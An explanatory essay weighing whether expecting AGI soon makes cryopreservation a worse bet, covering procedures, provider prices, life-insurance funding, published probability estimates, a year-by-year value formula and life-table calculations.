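# Does the Prospect of AGI Soon Make Cryopreservation a Worse Bet?

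## What does a person buy when they sign up for cryopreservation, and what would AGI change?

Cryopreservation, or cryonics, is the storage of a person's body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later technology can restore the person to conscious life. Organised cryonics began in the United States in the 1960s. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Evan Cooper founded the Life Extension Society in 1963, and four years later James Bedford, a 73-year-old psychologist, became the first person to be cryopreserved. His body remains in Arizona. Nobody has yet revived a cryopreserved person, and the technology to do so does not exist.

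Customers therefore pay for a chance of revival that depends on what science can do after their deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, might very quickly change what science can do. Some people who take cryonics seriously also expect AGI within a few years, and they disagree about whether this makes cryopreservation a worse purchase.

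### From legal death to liquid nitrogen

A cryonics provider can start work only once a doctor has declared the customer dead. Most brain cells are still intact at that moment, but they soon begin to break down without oxygen, so the provider sends a team to wait near a dying customer, a service called standby. After the declaration, the team cools the body in an ice bath, replaces the blood and pumps in protective chemicals called cryoprotectants, as Smithsonian magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* describes. Water in untreated tissue forms ice crystals that tear cells apart, but with enough cryoprotectant the tissue hardens into a glass-like solid instead, a process called vitrification. Technicians then cool the body to about −196°C and keep it in liquid nitrogen inside a large insulated tank. Chemical decay almost stops at that temperature,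 so two hundred years of storage should do little more harm than ten.

Some members choose neuropreservation, which stores only the head or brain. They reason that memory and personality lie in the brain, and that anyone able to repair a brain could also supply a body.

Nectome, an American company, uses a different method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which pumps an embalming chemical through the brain before cooling. Aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, bind proteins together and lock fine structure in place. The aim is to preserve the connectome, the full pattern of connections between brain cells. Tissue preserved this way cannot simply start working again, so the company does not plan to restart the body. It hopes for whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run its workings as a computer program.

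Fixation works best with almost no gap between life and preservation, and Nectome can achieve that only if the customer's death is scheduled. Its co-founder, Robert McIntyre, described the experience in 2018 as "identical to physician-assisted suicide", according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*. A customer therefore has to qualify for medically assisted dying. The American states that permit it limit it to adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit in Oregon, also uses aldehydes but doesn't require an assisted death, and instead flies technicians to a funeral home near the place of death. Some people have switched from conventional cryonics to its approach, though many in the field dispute that chemical fixation is better.

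The condition matters to anyone weighing AGI, because a healthy 35-year-old who expects it in eight years is unlikely to die of a slow terminal illness before then. An accident or a sudden collapse is more likely, and Nectome's procedure covers neither. Conventional cryonics can cover such deaths. R. Michael Perry, a 78-year-old writer on the subject, died in April 2026, the morning after a vehicle struck him. The Cryonics Society reported that Alcor, the provider that stores Bedford, had its response team on standby throughout and took Perry to its facility for cryopreservation. Someone who dies at the roadside, or whose body a coroner holds for an autopsy, has worse prospects.

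No procedure exists for anything after storage. Revival would mean either repairing the damage from preservation and from whatever killed the person, or reading the brain's structure well enough to run a copy. Tomorrow.bio, a provider in Berlin, tells customers only that future medicine "might be able to revive you". James Arrowood, Alcor's chief executive, calls revival "the lottery ticket". Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, thinks hardly any neuroscientists take the idea seriously.

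### Providers and prices

Cryopreservation is a tiny practice. Alcor, a nonprofit in Scottsdale, had about 1,600 members and 250 people in storage in March 2026, according to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026). The Cryonics Institute (2024), a nonprofit in Michigan, reported 2,255 members and 264 human "patients" (cryonicists' term for people in storage) on 1 December 2024. A comparison site, *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, more recently gave the Institute 276 patients and around 2,000 members. Fortune (2024) put the number of frozen people worldwide at around 500, but these two organisations alone now store more than that.

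| Provider | Whole body | Head or brain only | Dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $220,000 | $80,000 | $15 a year for each year of age at sign-up |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 (lifetime members) or $35,000 (annual members), without standby | Not offered | About $120 a year, or $1,250 once |
| Tomorrow Bio | €200,000 | €75,000 | €50 a month, or €15,000 once |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $100,000 | $45,000 | None needed to sign up |

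Nectome does not use this scheme of dues and later payment. In 2018 about 25 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, paid a refundable deposit of about $10,000 to join its waiting list. It now sells transferable preservations, so a healthy person can buy one for a parent or grandparent.

The Institute's low price leaves out standby, which outside contractors provide. *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, a 2025 comparison of providers, puts the full price at $113,000, made up of $35,000 for an annual member's preservation, $48,000 for a standby plan and $30,000 for stabilisation and transport. That is more than Alcor charges to preserve a head. Under the formula in Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums*, a person who joins at 30 pays $450 a year in dues. Observer's figure of "upwards of $100 a month" fits the formula only for someone who joins at 80, so it probably includes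 other charges.

Prices also change. Alcor's minimum for a whole body was $200,000 in 2022. Tomorrow Bio sold lifetime membership for €9,999 in 2025 and valued it at €15,000 by November 2026, according to Tomorrow.bio's *Giveaway*. The 2025 comparison listed most of Sparks's preservations at under $14,000, much less than the organisation charges now.

Of the $200,000 Alcor charged for cryopreservation in 2022, $115,000 went to a trust for long-term care, $60,000 to the procedure and $25,000 to the standby fund. Alcor intends to pay for storage solely from the income of its trusts, so that care can continue indefinitely. A buyer who expects revival technology within twenty years is therefore paying for much longer storage than they expect to need.

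### Paying by life insurance

Few members have $220,000 to set aside, and Alcor says the "vast majority" use life insurance instead. The member takes out a policy, makes Alcor its owner and beneficiary, and pays the premiums. After the member's legal death, the insurer pays Alcor. The payout must at least match the current price of preservation, and Alcor urges members to insure for more because the price rises. People with the cash can prepay. One kind of prepayment is held in a bank account and is refundable. Another is invested and covers dues for life, but is not refundable.

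Term insurance covers a fixed period, often twenty years, at a constant premium. If the member outlives that period, the policy ends and pays nothing. Permanent insurance, the simplest type of which is whole life, lasts until death. It costs more because the insurer will certainly have to pay if the member keeps paying the premiums. Part of each premium builds a cash value that the policyholder owns. Universal life is a permanent policy that lets the member vary the payments, and an indexed version ties the growth of the cash value to the stock market.

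Tomorrow Bio's insurance partner sells term cover to young people in good health from about $30 a month for whole-body preservation, or $7 for brain-only preservation. With annual dues of €500 (roughly $590), the cheapest whole-body arrangement comes to about $950 a year and the brain-only one to about $675. Each year's payments cover preservation only if the person dies that year.

Someone who expects AGI to end most deaths within two decades will find a term policy tempting, and will not mind if it expires. But if they are wrong and their health has worsened during the term, they may find no insurer willing to cover them, and Alcor cancels the membership of anyone whose policy ends without a replacement. Some term policies can be converted to permanent ones without a new medical examination, which removes much of this risk.

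### What AGI would change

People who expect AGI to matter for cryonics usually expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, which would then speed up medicine enormously. The milestone they have in mind is longevity escape velocity, the point after which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy per year. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years. If new treatments mean that a year later she can expect another 26, her likely date of death is moving away faster than she approaches it. Past that point, people who keep up with treatment would no longer die of ageing, though they could still die from a fall or a car crash.

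The other possibility is an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. A person's AGI timeline is their probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. It is "short" if most of the probability falls within about ten years. Two people with the same timeline can disagree about whether the outcome will be good.

The argument against signing up is that if AGI comes soon, the money will be wasted whether AGI goes well or badly. On this view, if AGI goes well, medicine will keep the person alive and they will never need to be preserved. If it goes badly, whatever kills everyone else will also destroy the storage tank or leave no one willing to open it. The argument is strongest for someone young and healthy who is confident about when AGI will arrive, since it assumes that AGI will arrive and have these effects before the person dies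 of something else.

Its opponents reply that a short timeline is a reason to expect to pay for fewer years of cover, but has little bearing on whether any one of those years is worth its price. A year's cover insures against dying that year, and a driver's chance of a fatal crash next March is the same whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060. Once in storage, the driver can wait for either date. The reply is weaker on the risk of catastrophe, because a disaster after the crash could still prevent the driver's revival.

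### From "Normal Cryonics" to a "cached thought"

The debate grew out of a community that had once argued for cryonics without reference to AI dates. In *Normal Cryonics*, Yudkowsky (2010), a writer on AI risk and the founder of the LessWrong forum, described a gathering in Florida where young people signed up for cryonics met older ones. He had expected eccentrics but found ordinary couples, scientists and sound technicians, some of whom had signed up their children at birth. He asked readers to imagine that everyone at their office was signed up, and he doubted they would then drop out and endure their colleagues' stares to save $300 a year. He concluded that people declined cryonics only out of habit. He also wrote that parents who could afford to sign up their children but did not were lousy parents.

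The $300 was a young person's price. A healthy 40-year-old man soon commented that he had been quoted $1,900 a year for a $200,000 whole-life policy. Others doubted that money was the obstacle. Steve Harris, a physician and an Alcor member since 1987, recalled that the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl had turned down a free preservation and eventually admitted that he could not get over the creepiness of it.

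Fifteen years later, many people on the same forum expected AGI soon and thought the danger was high. Martin Randall (2025), in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, asked whether they had revised their view of cryonics to match. A cached thought is LessWrong's term for a conclusion that someone repeats from memory without working it out again. "If AI timelines are short and AI risk is high, cryonics is less attractive," he wrote. He allowed that signing up was still correct under some preferences and beliefs, but he had expected the practice to become rarer and some of its advocates to change their minds in public, and he had not seen this happen. By Randall's account, Yudkowsky had said less about cryonics as his fear of catastrophe rose. When he raised it again, he was addressing people who wanted AGI soon so that they would not have to die, and he recommended cryonics over a rush to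 build AGI.

As one reply pointed out, the two beliefs in Randall's sentence can affect the case for cryopreservation in opposite ways. Storage offers no protection from extinction, but if AGI is near, the provider needs to survive fewer years before revival becomes possible.

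## How is the worth of the arrangement calculated, and where does the AGI date enter?

Cryonicists were estimating the value of preservation long before anyone asked how AGI dates might change it. They list everything that has to go right between death and revival, guess the chance of each step, and multiply the chances. A 1989 article in *Cryonics* defended this method by arguing that nobody could yet prove cryonics works, so people had to reason about it as they do about future earthquakes on the San Andreas fault.

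### Multiplying guesses

Later writers often start from economist Robin Hanson's *Break Cryonics Down* (2009). Hanson asked readers to suppose that they die soon and a provider freezes them with its usual quality, then listed ten conditions for living again in 2090 as a whole-brain emulation. Civilisation has to survive and keep improving its technology, the provider has to keep the body frozen throughout, and someone has to be willing and allowed to pay for revival. Five conditions concern the science: working models of the relevant brain cells, freezing that preserved the details those models need, scanning that is cheap and detailed enough, software that can rejoin connections across slices and cracks, and computers fast enough to run the result. Finally, the simulated life has to be worth living, and the customer has to care about the copy as much as about their own child.

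The chance given for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ten steps at 90% each give an overall chance of about one in three, and ten at 80% give about 10%. Hanson used 80% for every step except the models of brain cells, which he put at 50%, and got roughly 6%.

Hanson estimated the value of cryopreservation for someone who earns $50,000 a year and values a year of life at twice that. A long life worth $100,000 a year, discounted at 2% a year, has a present value of $100,000 ÷ 0.02, or $5 million. Hanson halved this because a person might only half identify with the copy, then multiplied by a 5% chance of revival to get $125,000, about the price of the most expensive preservation at the time. He started discounting only at revival, so in his calculation a revival in 2040 is worth the same as one in 2090 unless its probability differs.

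Hanson wrote the post after a recorded conversation with a fellow economist, Tyler Cowen, who found cryonics implausible as a whole and would not break his doubt down into parts. Cowen replied that Hanson's estimate was just as holistic. Other people's estimates using Hanson's method lend Cowen some support.

Jeff Kaufman's *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011) has a longer list, with 27 ways to fail. It starts with problems before death, such as botched paperwork and losing the income that pays the dues, and continues with sudden death, dementia and relatives who refuse to cooperate. Kaufman made each guess conditional on the earlier failures not having happened. For example, he guessed the chance that the provider goes bankrupt given that society has not collapsed, because otherwise a collapse would count twice.

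Kaufman put the overall chance of revival at about 0.2%. He would pay at most $10,000 a year for certain revival and expected membership to cost $300 a year, so he needed odds of at least 1 in 33, about fifteen times his estimate.

In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman described asking five friends nearly the same questions on a bus from New York. Everyone settled on an answer before hearing the others'. The most optimistic passenger gave cryonics a 65% chance of success, while Kaufman, who had grown more pessimistic, gave it 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain even when carried out perfectly. One passenger saw no chance of failure at that step, while Kaufman put the chance of failure at 95%. Ben, the next most pessimistic passenger overall, put it at 33%. If Kaufman had used Ben's figure and kept his other answers,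 his estimate would have risen to about 1 in 110.

A neuroscientist's comment on LessWrong had pushed Kaufman towards 95%. The neuroscientist argued that the strength of the connections between brain cells is irretrievably lost once the cell membranes at those connections distort. Others replied that the neuroscientist had described a loss of function, which is different from a loss of information. Similarly, a computer may be unable to read a deleted file that a laboratory can still recover.

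Other estimates are just as far apart. *Plastination versus Cryonics* reports that Steven Harris put the chance at 0.2% to 15% in 1989, and that R. Michael Perry put it at 13% to 77%. In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle puts it at 85% or more, but he assumes good preservation, the arrival of the necessary nanotechnology and no dystopia, which rules out most of the possible failures Kaufman counted. *LessWrong and cryonics* combines about 3,350 answers from the LessWrong surveys of 2009 to 2014. The median was 10%, the mean was 21%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 30%.

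### How long lists mislead

Some of this spread comes from how people draw up the list. Commenters on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* pointed out that someone who never gives any step more than 99% can bring a sound plan down to 37% by dividing it into a hundred steps. Conversely, someone who lists a hundred independent routes to success and gives each at least 1% reaches at least 63%. Grouping all the failures into one or two broad categories also makes success look more likely.

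Short lists also cause errors, because people forget what is not on them. The commenters discussed a 1978 study in which people judged how likely different causes were when a car would not start. When the researchers left important causes off the list, people assigned too little of those causes' probability to "other", and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

These problems affect the absolute figure much more than comparisons. As *Plastination versus Cryonics* notes, the steps are multiplied together, so improving any one of them by a given proportion raises the total by the same proportion. If an early AGI raised the chance that a provider lasts until revival from 50% to 75%, the total would rise by half, whether it had started at 0.2% or at 20%. People who disagree widely about the odds of cryonics working can therefore still agree on the proportional effect of a change in AGI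 dates.

### One formula

Hanson left out the chance of dying in any particular year, because he assumed the death. Kaufman included the whole life but not its separate years. An AGI date can be placed properly only if the calculation goes year by year:

V = Σ (d × q × r × W − c) − K

V is the value of membership. The sum runs over the years in which the person is alive, still subject to ageing and disease, and paying. The other letters stand for the following:

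- d is the chance of ordinary death in that year.
- q is the chance that such a death leads to adequate preservation, meaning that the team arrives in time and the brain keeps the information that revival needs.
- r is the chance of revival after adequate preservation. It covers the survival of the provider, the absence of a catastrophe, the arrival of the technology and someone's willingness to use it.
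- W is the worth of the revived life to the person, in today's dollars.
- c is the year's cost in dues and insurance premium.
- K is the one-off cost of joining, including the paperwork and the time.

If AGI soon led to longevity escape velocity, the sum would cover fewer years. A woman of 30 who would otherwise need cover until 85 has 55 years to add up, but only ten if the cures arrive when she is 40. She stops paying when she stops needing cover, so the sum leaves out the later costs as well as the later benefits. niplav's *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2020) treats the date this way, ending membership in the year when ageing stops killing people.

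The AGI date also changes r. In *Cryonics*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson says he hopes to return as an emulation because he expects that route to open first. The provider could fail during a longer wait. An early AGI could therefore raise r by shortening the wait, or lower it by causing a catastrophe. W may change as well, since a person revived in 2045 would find a different world, with different people still alive, than a person revived in 2200.

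Revising her AGI date changes neither d nor q for the coming year. This holds for q only if "adequate" means that the information is still in the brain. If it meant "good enough for the tools of 2060", q would change with better tools, so the formula includes the effect of better tools in r.

The AGI date affects which deaths the sum includes. To estimate the chance of dying too suddenly for preservation, Kaufman added the shares of American deaths in 2007 caused by accidents (5%) and homicide (0.8%), and rounded up to 6%. Those figures cover all ages, and he noted that accidents were the most likely cause of death for a man his age. For someone who expects to need cover only between 30 and 40, the relevant causes of death are those at these ages, which give a lower q.

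### A worked example

Setting the bracket in the formula to zero gives the break-even value, W = c ÷ (d × q × r), which is how much a person must value revival for a year's cover to justify its cost. The table uses round figures of 0.6 for q and 5% for r, and assumes an insurance payout large enough for Alcor's $80,000 head-only preservation.

| | Age 30 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ordinary death in the year (d) | 0.15% | 3.5% |
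| Premium | $150 | $3,500 |
| Dues | $525 | $525 |
| Cost of the year's cover (c) | $675 | $4,025 |
| Chance that the cover leads to revival (d × q × r) | 0.0045% | 0.105% |
| Break-even value | $15 million | $3.8 million |

The arrangement is a better deal at 75 than at 30, even though the older person pays six times as much. Premiums rise with the risk of death, so they account for about $3.3 million of the break-even value at both ages. Dues do not rise with risk, so they add $11.7 million at 30 but only $0.5 million at 75. A young member is therefore mostly paying to belong to an organisation whose services they are very unlikely to need that year.

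The $525 was Alcor's standard rate in 2016. Under its current formula, a person who joins at 30 pays $450 in dues, which lowers the break-even value at that age to $13.3 million. Someone who first joins at 75 pays $1,125, and the break-even value is $4.4 million. Tomorrow Bio's cheapest brain-only arrangement costs about $675 a year, the same as in the table. Its whole-body arrangement costs about $950 a year and has a break-even value of $21 million.

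The probabilities affect the break-even value far more than the prices do. If q is 0.3 for a 30-year-old, because young people so often die suddenly, the break-even value doubles to $30 million. The middle half of the LessWrong answers for q × r runs from 1% to 30%, which gives a break-even value of $45 million at 1% and $1.5 million at 30%.

Estimates of W also differ enormously. Hanson's method gives $2.5 million, or $5 million for someone who identifies fully with the copy. niplav expects a revived person to live about 4,000 years and does not discount future years, so W would be $400 million at Hanson's $100,000 a year. A 30-year-old should not buy cover if W is $2.5 million, but if W is $400 million, the AGI date would have to reduce r enormously to change the decision to buy.

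### Three values that the dispute runs together

For a person dying now, death is certain, so d no longer matters. If they put W at $5 million and accept the other figures in the table, preservation is worth 0.6 × 5% × $5 million, or $150,000, against Alcor's price of $80,000. Hanson priced this case. The number of years until AGI affects the value only through r and W, and a participant in the discussion under *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* accepted that short timelines might even favour preservation for somebody who will die tomorrow.

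A year's cover is worth $5,250 and costs $4,025 at age 75, but at age 30 it is worth $225 and costs $675. If premiums keep the same ratio to risk throughout life, cover becomes worth more than it costs when the yearly chance of death passes about 1%, which happens in the early sixties.

The value of lifelong membership is the sum of the early years, when cover is worth less than it costs, and the later years, when it is worth more. Under the same assumptions, and before any discounting, a 30-year-old who pays for 50 years until an ordinary death comes out about $24,000 ahead. If AGI ends ageing when she is 40, she pays $5,250 in dues over the decade for a net insurance benefit of about $750, and loses roughly $4,500. The early AGI date makes the total negative without changing the value of any single year, because it removes the years in which cover was worth buying. The early losses are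 a reason to delay joining even without AGI, unless she fears that illness will make her uninsurable before sixty.

Kaufman's test of 1 in 33 applies to lifelong membership, since he compared a yearly payment with revival at the end of a whole life. *Running the numbers*, an earlier LessWrong post, used a measure closer to the break-even value, dividing the money spent by the resulting percentage-point drop in the chance of permanent death. By that measure, the 30-year-old in the table pays $150,000 per point.

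### When the date makes no difference

The claim that the value of cover is "independent" of AGI timelines is ambiguous. It is right about the chance of dying next year and the chance of a good preservation after death.

They may also mean that cover gives the same value for money however long it lasts, because costs and benefits end together. This is true if the member pays each year for that year's risk, can cancel at will, and gets the same ratio of benefit to cost every year. But the table shows that the ratio changes with age. Prepayment also makes the value depend on how long the cover is needed. *The cost of cryopreservation* puts the premium on a guaranteed lifelong policy for a healthy young adult at about 0.5% of the payout a year. On $80,000 that is $400, against $150 for term cover, and the difference mostly pays for cover in old age. Tomorrow Bio's €15,000 lifetime dues equal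 25 years of monthly payments, so they are a poor purchase for someone who expects to need ten years of membership. The Cryonics Institute's $1,250 lifetime dues equal only about ten years of its annual dues.

The same applies to the joining cost, K. If the reading and paperwork take 40 hours and the person values an hour at $50, K is $2,000. That is $40 a year over fifty years of cover, but $400 a year over five years, which is more than half the annual cost in the table.

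The stronger claim, that a year's cover is worth the same whatever the AGI date, also requires r and W to stay the same. They could if the benefit of a shorter wait happened to cancel the added risk of catastrophe, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

The steps to revival are not statistically independent. The AGI date affects several of them at once, so learning that one succeeded can change the probability of another. Suppose someone thinks early and late AGI are equally likely. With early AGI, they give the provider a 90% chance of lasting until revival and the world a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With late AGI, the figures are 30% and 90%. Multiplying the averages, 60% and 70%, gives 42%. But the correct chance of both is 36%, the average of 45% for early AGI and 27% for late AGI. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to calculate r for each possible date before averaging.

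## If AGI soon cures ageing and disease, is there anything left to insure against?

A healthy woman of 30 who expects AGI to bring cures for ageing and disease within ten years has good reason to think that cryopreservation cover would be a waste of money. At current American death rates, her chance of dying before she turns 40 is about 1.1%, and a man's is about 2.2%. If 60% of such deaths led to adequate preservation, and revival then had a 5% chance, ten years of cover would give her about a 1 in 3,100 chance of being revived. Without the cures she would eventually die, and on the same assumptions lifelong cover would give her about a 1 in 33 chance.

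More, a philosopher who once ran Alcor, writes in *Cryonics as Plan A* that many people who like the idea of cryonics already call it their "plan B" and rely on life extension arriving in time. He thinks people could lose their lives because of this attitude.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion gave a sharper version of the argument against signing up: most of the chance of revival lies in futures where technology advances enormously within a century or so, because providers may not last much longer than that. But in many of those futures, progress is fast enough that someone who is young today gets the cures while still alive. On this view, cryopreservation helps only if progress comes "soon but not too soon".

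Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks cures are equally likely to arrive in ten years or not in her lifetime. In the early case, she would have a 1.6% chance of dying first (the average for men and women), and anyone preserved would have a 20% chance of revival. In the late case, she would certainly die, but the chance of revival would be only 2%. Averaged over the two cases, her chance of dying and then being revived is about 1.2%. Multiplying her average chance of death by the average chance of revival would give 5.6%, which is too high because revival is more likely in the case where she is less likely to need it.

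### What AI leaders forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could make biological discovery at least ten times faster, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, he speculated that this could cure most diseases and double human life expectancy. He thought such AI might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

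Amodei has since become more definite. In September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that he expected cures for most diseases in five to ten years. Anthropic's model, Claude, had just discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way of editing genes. In November, Amodei repeated the forecast in a video for investors before the company's stock market listing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) called it his "latest wild prediction", and Ramesh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* that other leaders doubted it was realistic.

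The November forecast is narrower than the headlines suggest. Amodei said only that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems for medicine in under ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) also notes that the 2024 essay counted the years from the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease. On that reading, AGI in 2030 would bring the cures between 2035 and 2040.

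Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, has been nearly as optimistic. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so. In August 2026 he stepped down as head of Google DeepMind, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs. He told his staff that AGI now felt within reach.

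Isomorphic has plenty of money and partners. It signed agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion and began working with a third, Merck, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026). But the company, founded in 2021, had yet to test a drug in people, and CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI* reported that autumn that its first clinical trials were due to start only this year. So a person can believe that AGI is very near and still run a drug company that takes five years to reach its first trial.

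In July 2026 Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around research. The following month he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). Earlier forecasts of life extension have failed.

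### From AGI to a treatment

Even with an accurate forecast of discoveries, a patient would not know when she could have the treatment. An AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, but somebody still has to run it and check that others can reproduce the result. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, researchers must then show that the treatment works and is safe in trials that can take years, companies must learn to manufacture it, and regulators must review the evidence. The patient then needs a doctor who offers it and a way to pay.

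Suppose AGI arrives in 2029. If it takes two years to find a treatment, five to test and approve it, and two more before an ordinary hospital offers it, patients get it in 2038. Someone who expects cures as soon as AGI arrives has left out nine years of the ordinary risk of dying. Better AI could shorten this by picking treatments that are less likely to fail in trials, and a government might speed up approval. The wait to see whether patients are still well five years later is harder to shorten, especially for a treatment meant to slow ageing.

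Curing four diseases would also fall short of longevity escape velocity. A person no longer at risk from cancer or heart disease can still die of a stroke, an infection or a fall, and that risk grows with age. Doubling life expectancy would not end ageing either, but it would give most people living today several more decades in which someone might find a way to end it.

However, medical progress before escape velocity strengthens the case against signing up. If treatments arrive one at a time, the yearly chance of death falls gradually, and fewer people die while waiting than current death rates imply.

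### The chance of dying first

Official life tables show how much these delays matter at different ages. A life table estimates how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each age if death rates stayed at one year's levels. The percentages below come from the survivor numbers for the whole American population in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026).

| Age now | Death within 5 years | Death within 15 years | Death within 50 years |
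|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 40% |
| 55 | 3.3% | 15% | Over 99% |
| 75 | 16% | 63% | 100% |

For example, of 98,027 people alive at 30, 95,262 are still alive at 45, so 2,765 (2.8%) die in between.

The 15-year column roughly fits a forecast of AGI in five or six years and treatments about nine years later. If that forecast is right, a 30-year-old has a 97% chance of never needing preservation. But a 55-year-old has about a one-in-seven chance of dying before the treatments arrive, and a 75-year-old has a nearly two-in-three chance.

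A delay in the treatments matters much more for an old person than for a young one. If they come after ten years instead of five, the chance of dying before they arrive rises from 0.7% to 1.6% at age 30, and from 16% to 38% at age 75.

These are averages for the whole population. Between 30 and 45, 3.7% of men die, compared with 1.9% of women. The averages also include smokers and people who are already ill, so a healthy person who has just passed an insurer's medical exam faces lower risks, and someone with heart failure faces much higher ones.

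Someone with a terminal illness is in a different position from the healthy 30-year-old, even if they are the same age. Suppose a woman has an illness that kills half of those who have it each year. She has a 25% chance of living two years and a 3% chance of living five. If the cure reaches hospitals in five years, she will almost certainly die before then, unless she can join a trial. Even if researchers discover a cure tomorrow, she is likely to die while they are still testing it.

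The AGI date therefore gives her little reason to refuse preservation, unless she expects treatments within months. But if she isn't already insured, she probably won't find an insurer to cover her and will have to pay the full price in cash. People who wait until they need preservation are betting that they can afford it then, as well as that AGI will come in time.

### Accidents after ageing is cured

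Medicine that ends ageing would still leave some deaths to insure against. The death rate of young adults gives a rough idea of how many, since few of them die of age-related disease. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, a 20-year-old American man has a 0.12% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old woman has a 0.044% chance. If people kept those rates for good, about 6% of men and 2% of women would die in any 50 years. The average man would live about 800 more years and the average woman about 2,300.

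Other estimates differ because they leave out different causes of death. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by niplav, cites three figures for life expectancy once ageing is cured: roughly 1,000 years as a conservative guess, 2,850 years if only accidents can kill, and 8,938 years from data on accidents and homicides. It uses their average, 4,260 years, as the life expectancy of a revived person.

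The remaining deaths would often make good preservation difficult. A commenter on niplav's analysis, who had worked on investigations of fatal car crashes, said that many victims have massive head injuries or lie for hours before a cryonics team could reach them. The commenter thought that only about 10% die later in hospital, where a team would have time to prepare, but called this "a complete guess". niplav is more hopeful and assumes that preservation after an accidental death is 55% as good as after a controlled one.

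Cover would be poor value at these low death rates if dues and the odds of revival stayed as they are. Suppose the risk of death is 0.084% a year, the average at age 20, and 30% of deaths lead to adequate preservation. With dues of $450 and a premium of about $84, the break-even value is around $42 million, against $15 million for the 30-year-old in the earlier example. But if ageing could be stopped, revival might also be much more likely, and a 50% chance of revival would lower the break-even value to about $4 million. Providers might also charge less for members with such low death rates.

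### Does the cost shrink with the benefit?

The best reply to the argument from early cures is about what people pay, and it came up in a LessWrong thread whose author had offered $500 to anyone who could persuade him to cancel his cryonics membership. One commenter asked him to imagine a young person who is 90% sure of being alive in 40 years and expects immortality to arrive around then. Because this person has only a 10% chance of needing preservation, the commenter concluded that signing up is worth about a tenth of what it would be if the technology came later.

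Another participant replied that this would be true of a non-refundable lifetime subscription, but that people pay for cryonics by the year. Insurers set premiums largely by the yearly risk of death, and members can stop paying whenever they like. The young person pays for 40 years of low risk, which costs roughly 10% as much as lifelong cover, and then cancels. The benefit is also a tenth as large, so each dollar buys about as much as before. The participant compared this to fire insurance, since people don't refuse to insure a house this year because fires may be harmless in 2075.

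The first commenter accepted the point, though he thought some of the effect remained because members pay part of the cost early. The 10% was reasonable for a 20-year-old, since about 10.5% of Americans of that age die before 60 at current rates. For a 30-year-old, the chance of dying within 40 years is 20%.

We can calculate the remaining effect from the life table. Suppose insurance for Alcor's head-only preservation costs $1,000 per percentage point of the chance of dying, as in the earlier example, and members pay Alcor's current dues. The table compares cures that arrive in ten years with cures that never arrive. It counts dues only for the years the member is likely to be alive.

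| Age at joining | Chance of needing the cover within ten years | Expected cost of ten years' cover | Cost per percentage point | Cost per point if cures never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.6% | $6,100 | $3,700 | $1,230 |
| 55 | 8.2% | $16,100 | $2,000 | $1,230 |
| 75 | 37.5% | $46,900 | $1,250 | $1,140 |

The last two columns would be the same if costs shrank in proportion to benefits. They are nearly the same at 75, so the reply is right for old members, because early cures reduce what they pay almost as much as what they get. But early cures make each point of protection about 60% more expensive at 55 and three times as expensive at 30, where the benefit shrinks by a factor of 61 and the cost by a factor of only 20.

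This happens because dues do not rise with a member's risk of death. A provider could remove most of the difference by scaling dues to that risk.

The reading and paperwork needed to join, estimated earlier at $2,000, make the problem worse. They add about $20 to the cost of each percentage point for a 30-year-old who stays a member for life, and about $1,200 if she needs cover for only ten years. Alcor's 2016 schedule also had a $300 sign-up fee, according to the cost calculation in niplav's code. She can't get the time or the fee back by cancelling.

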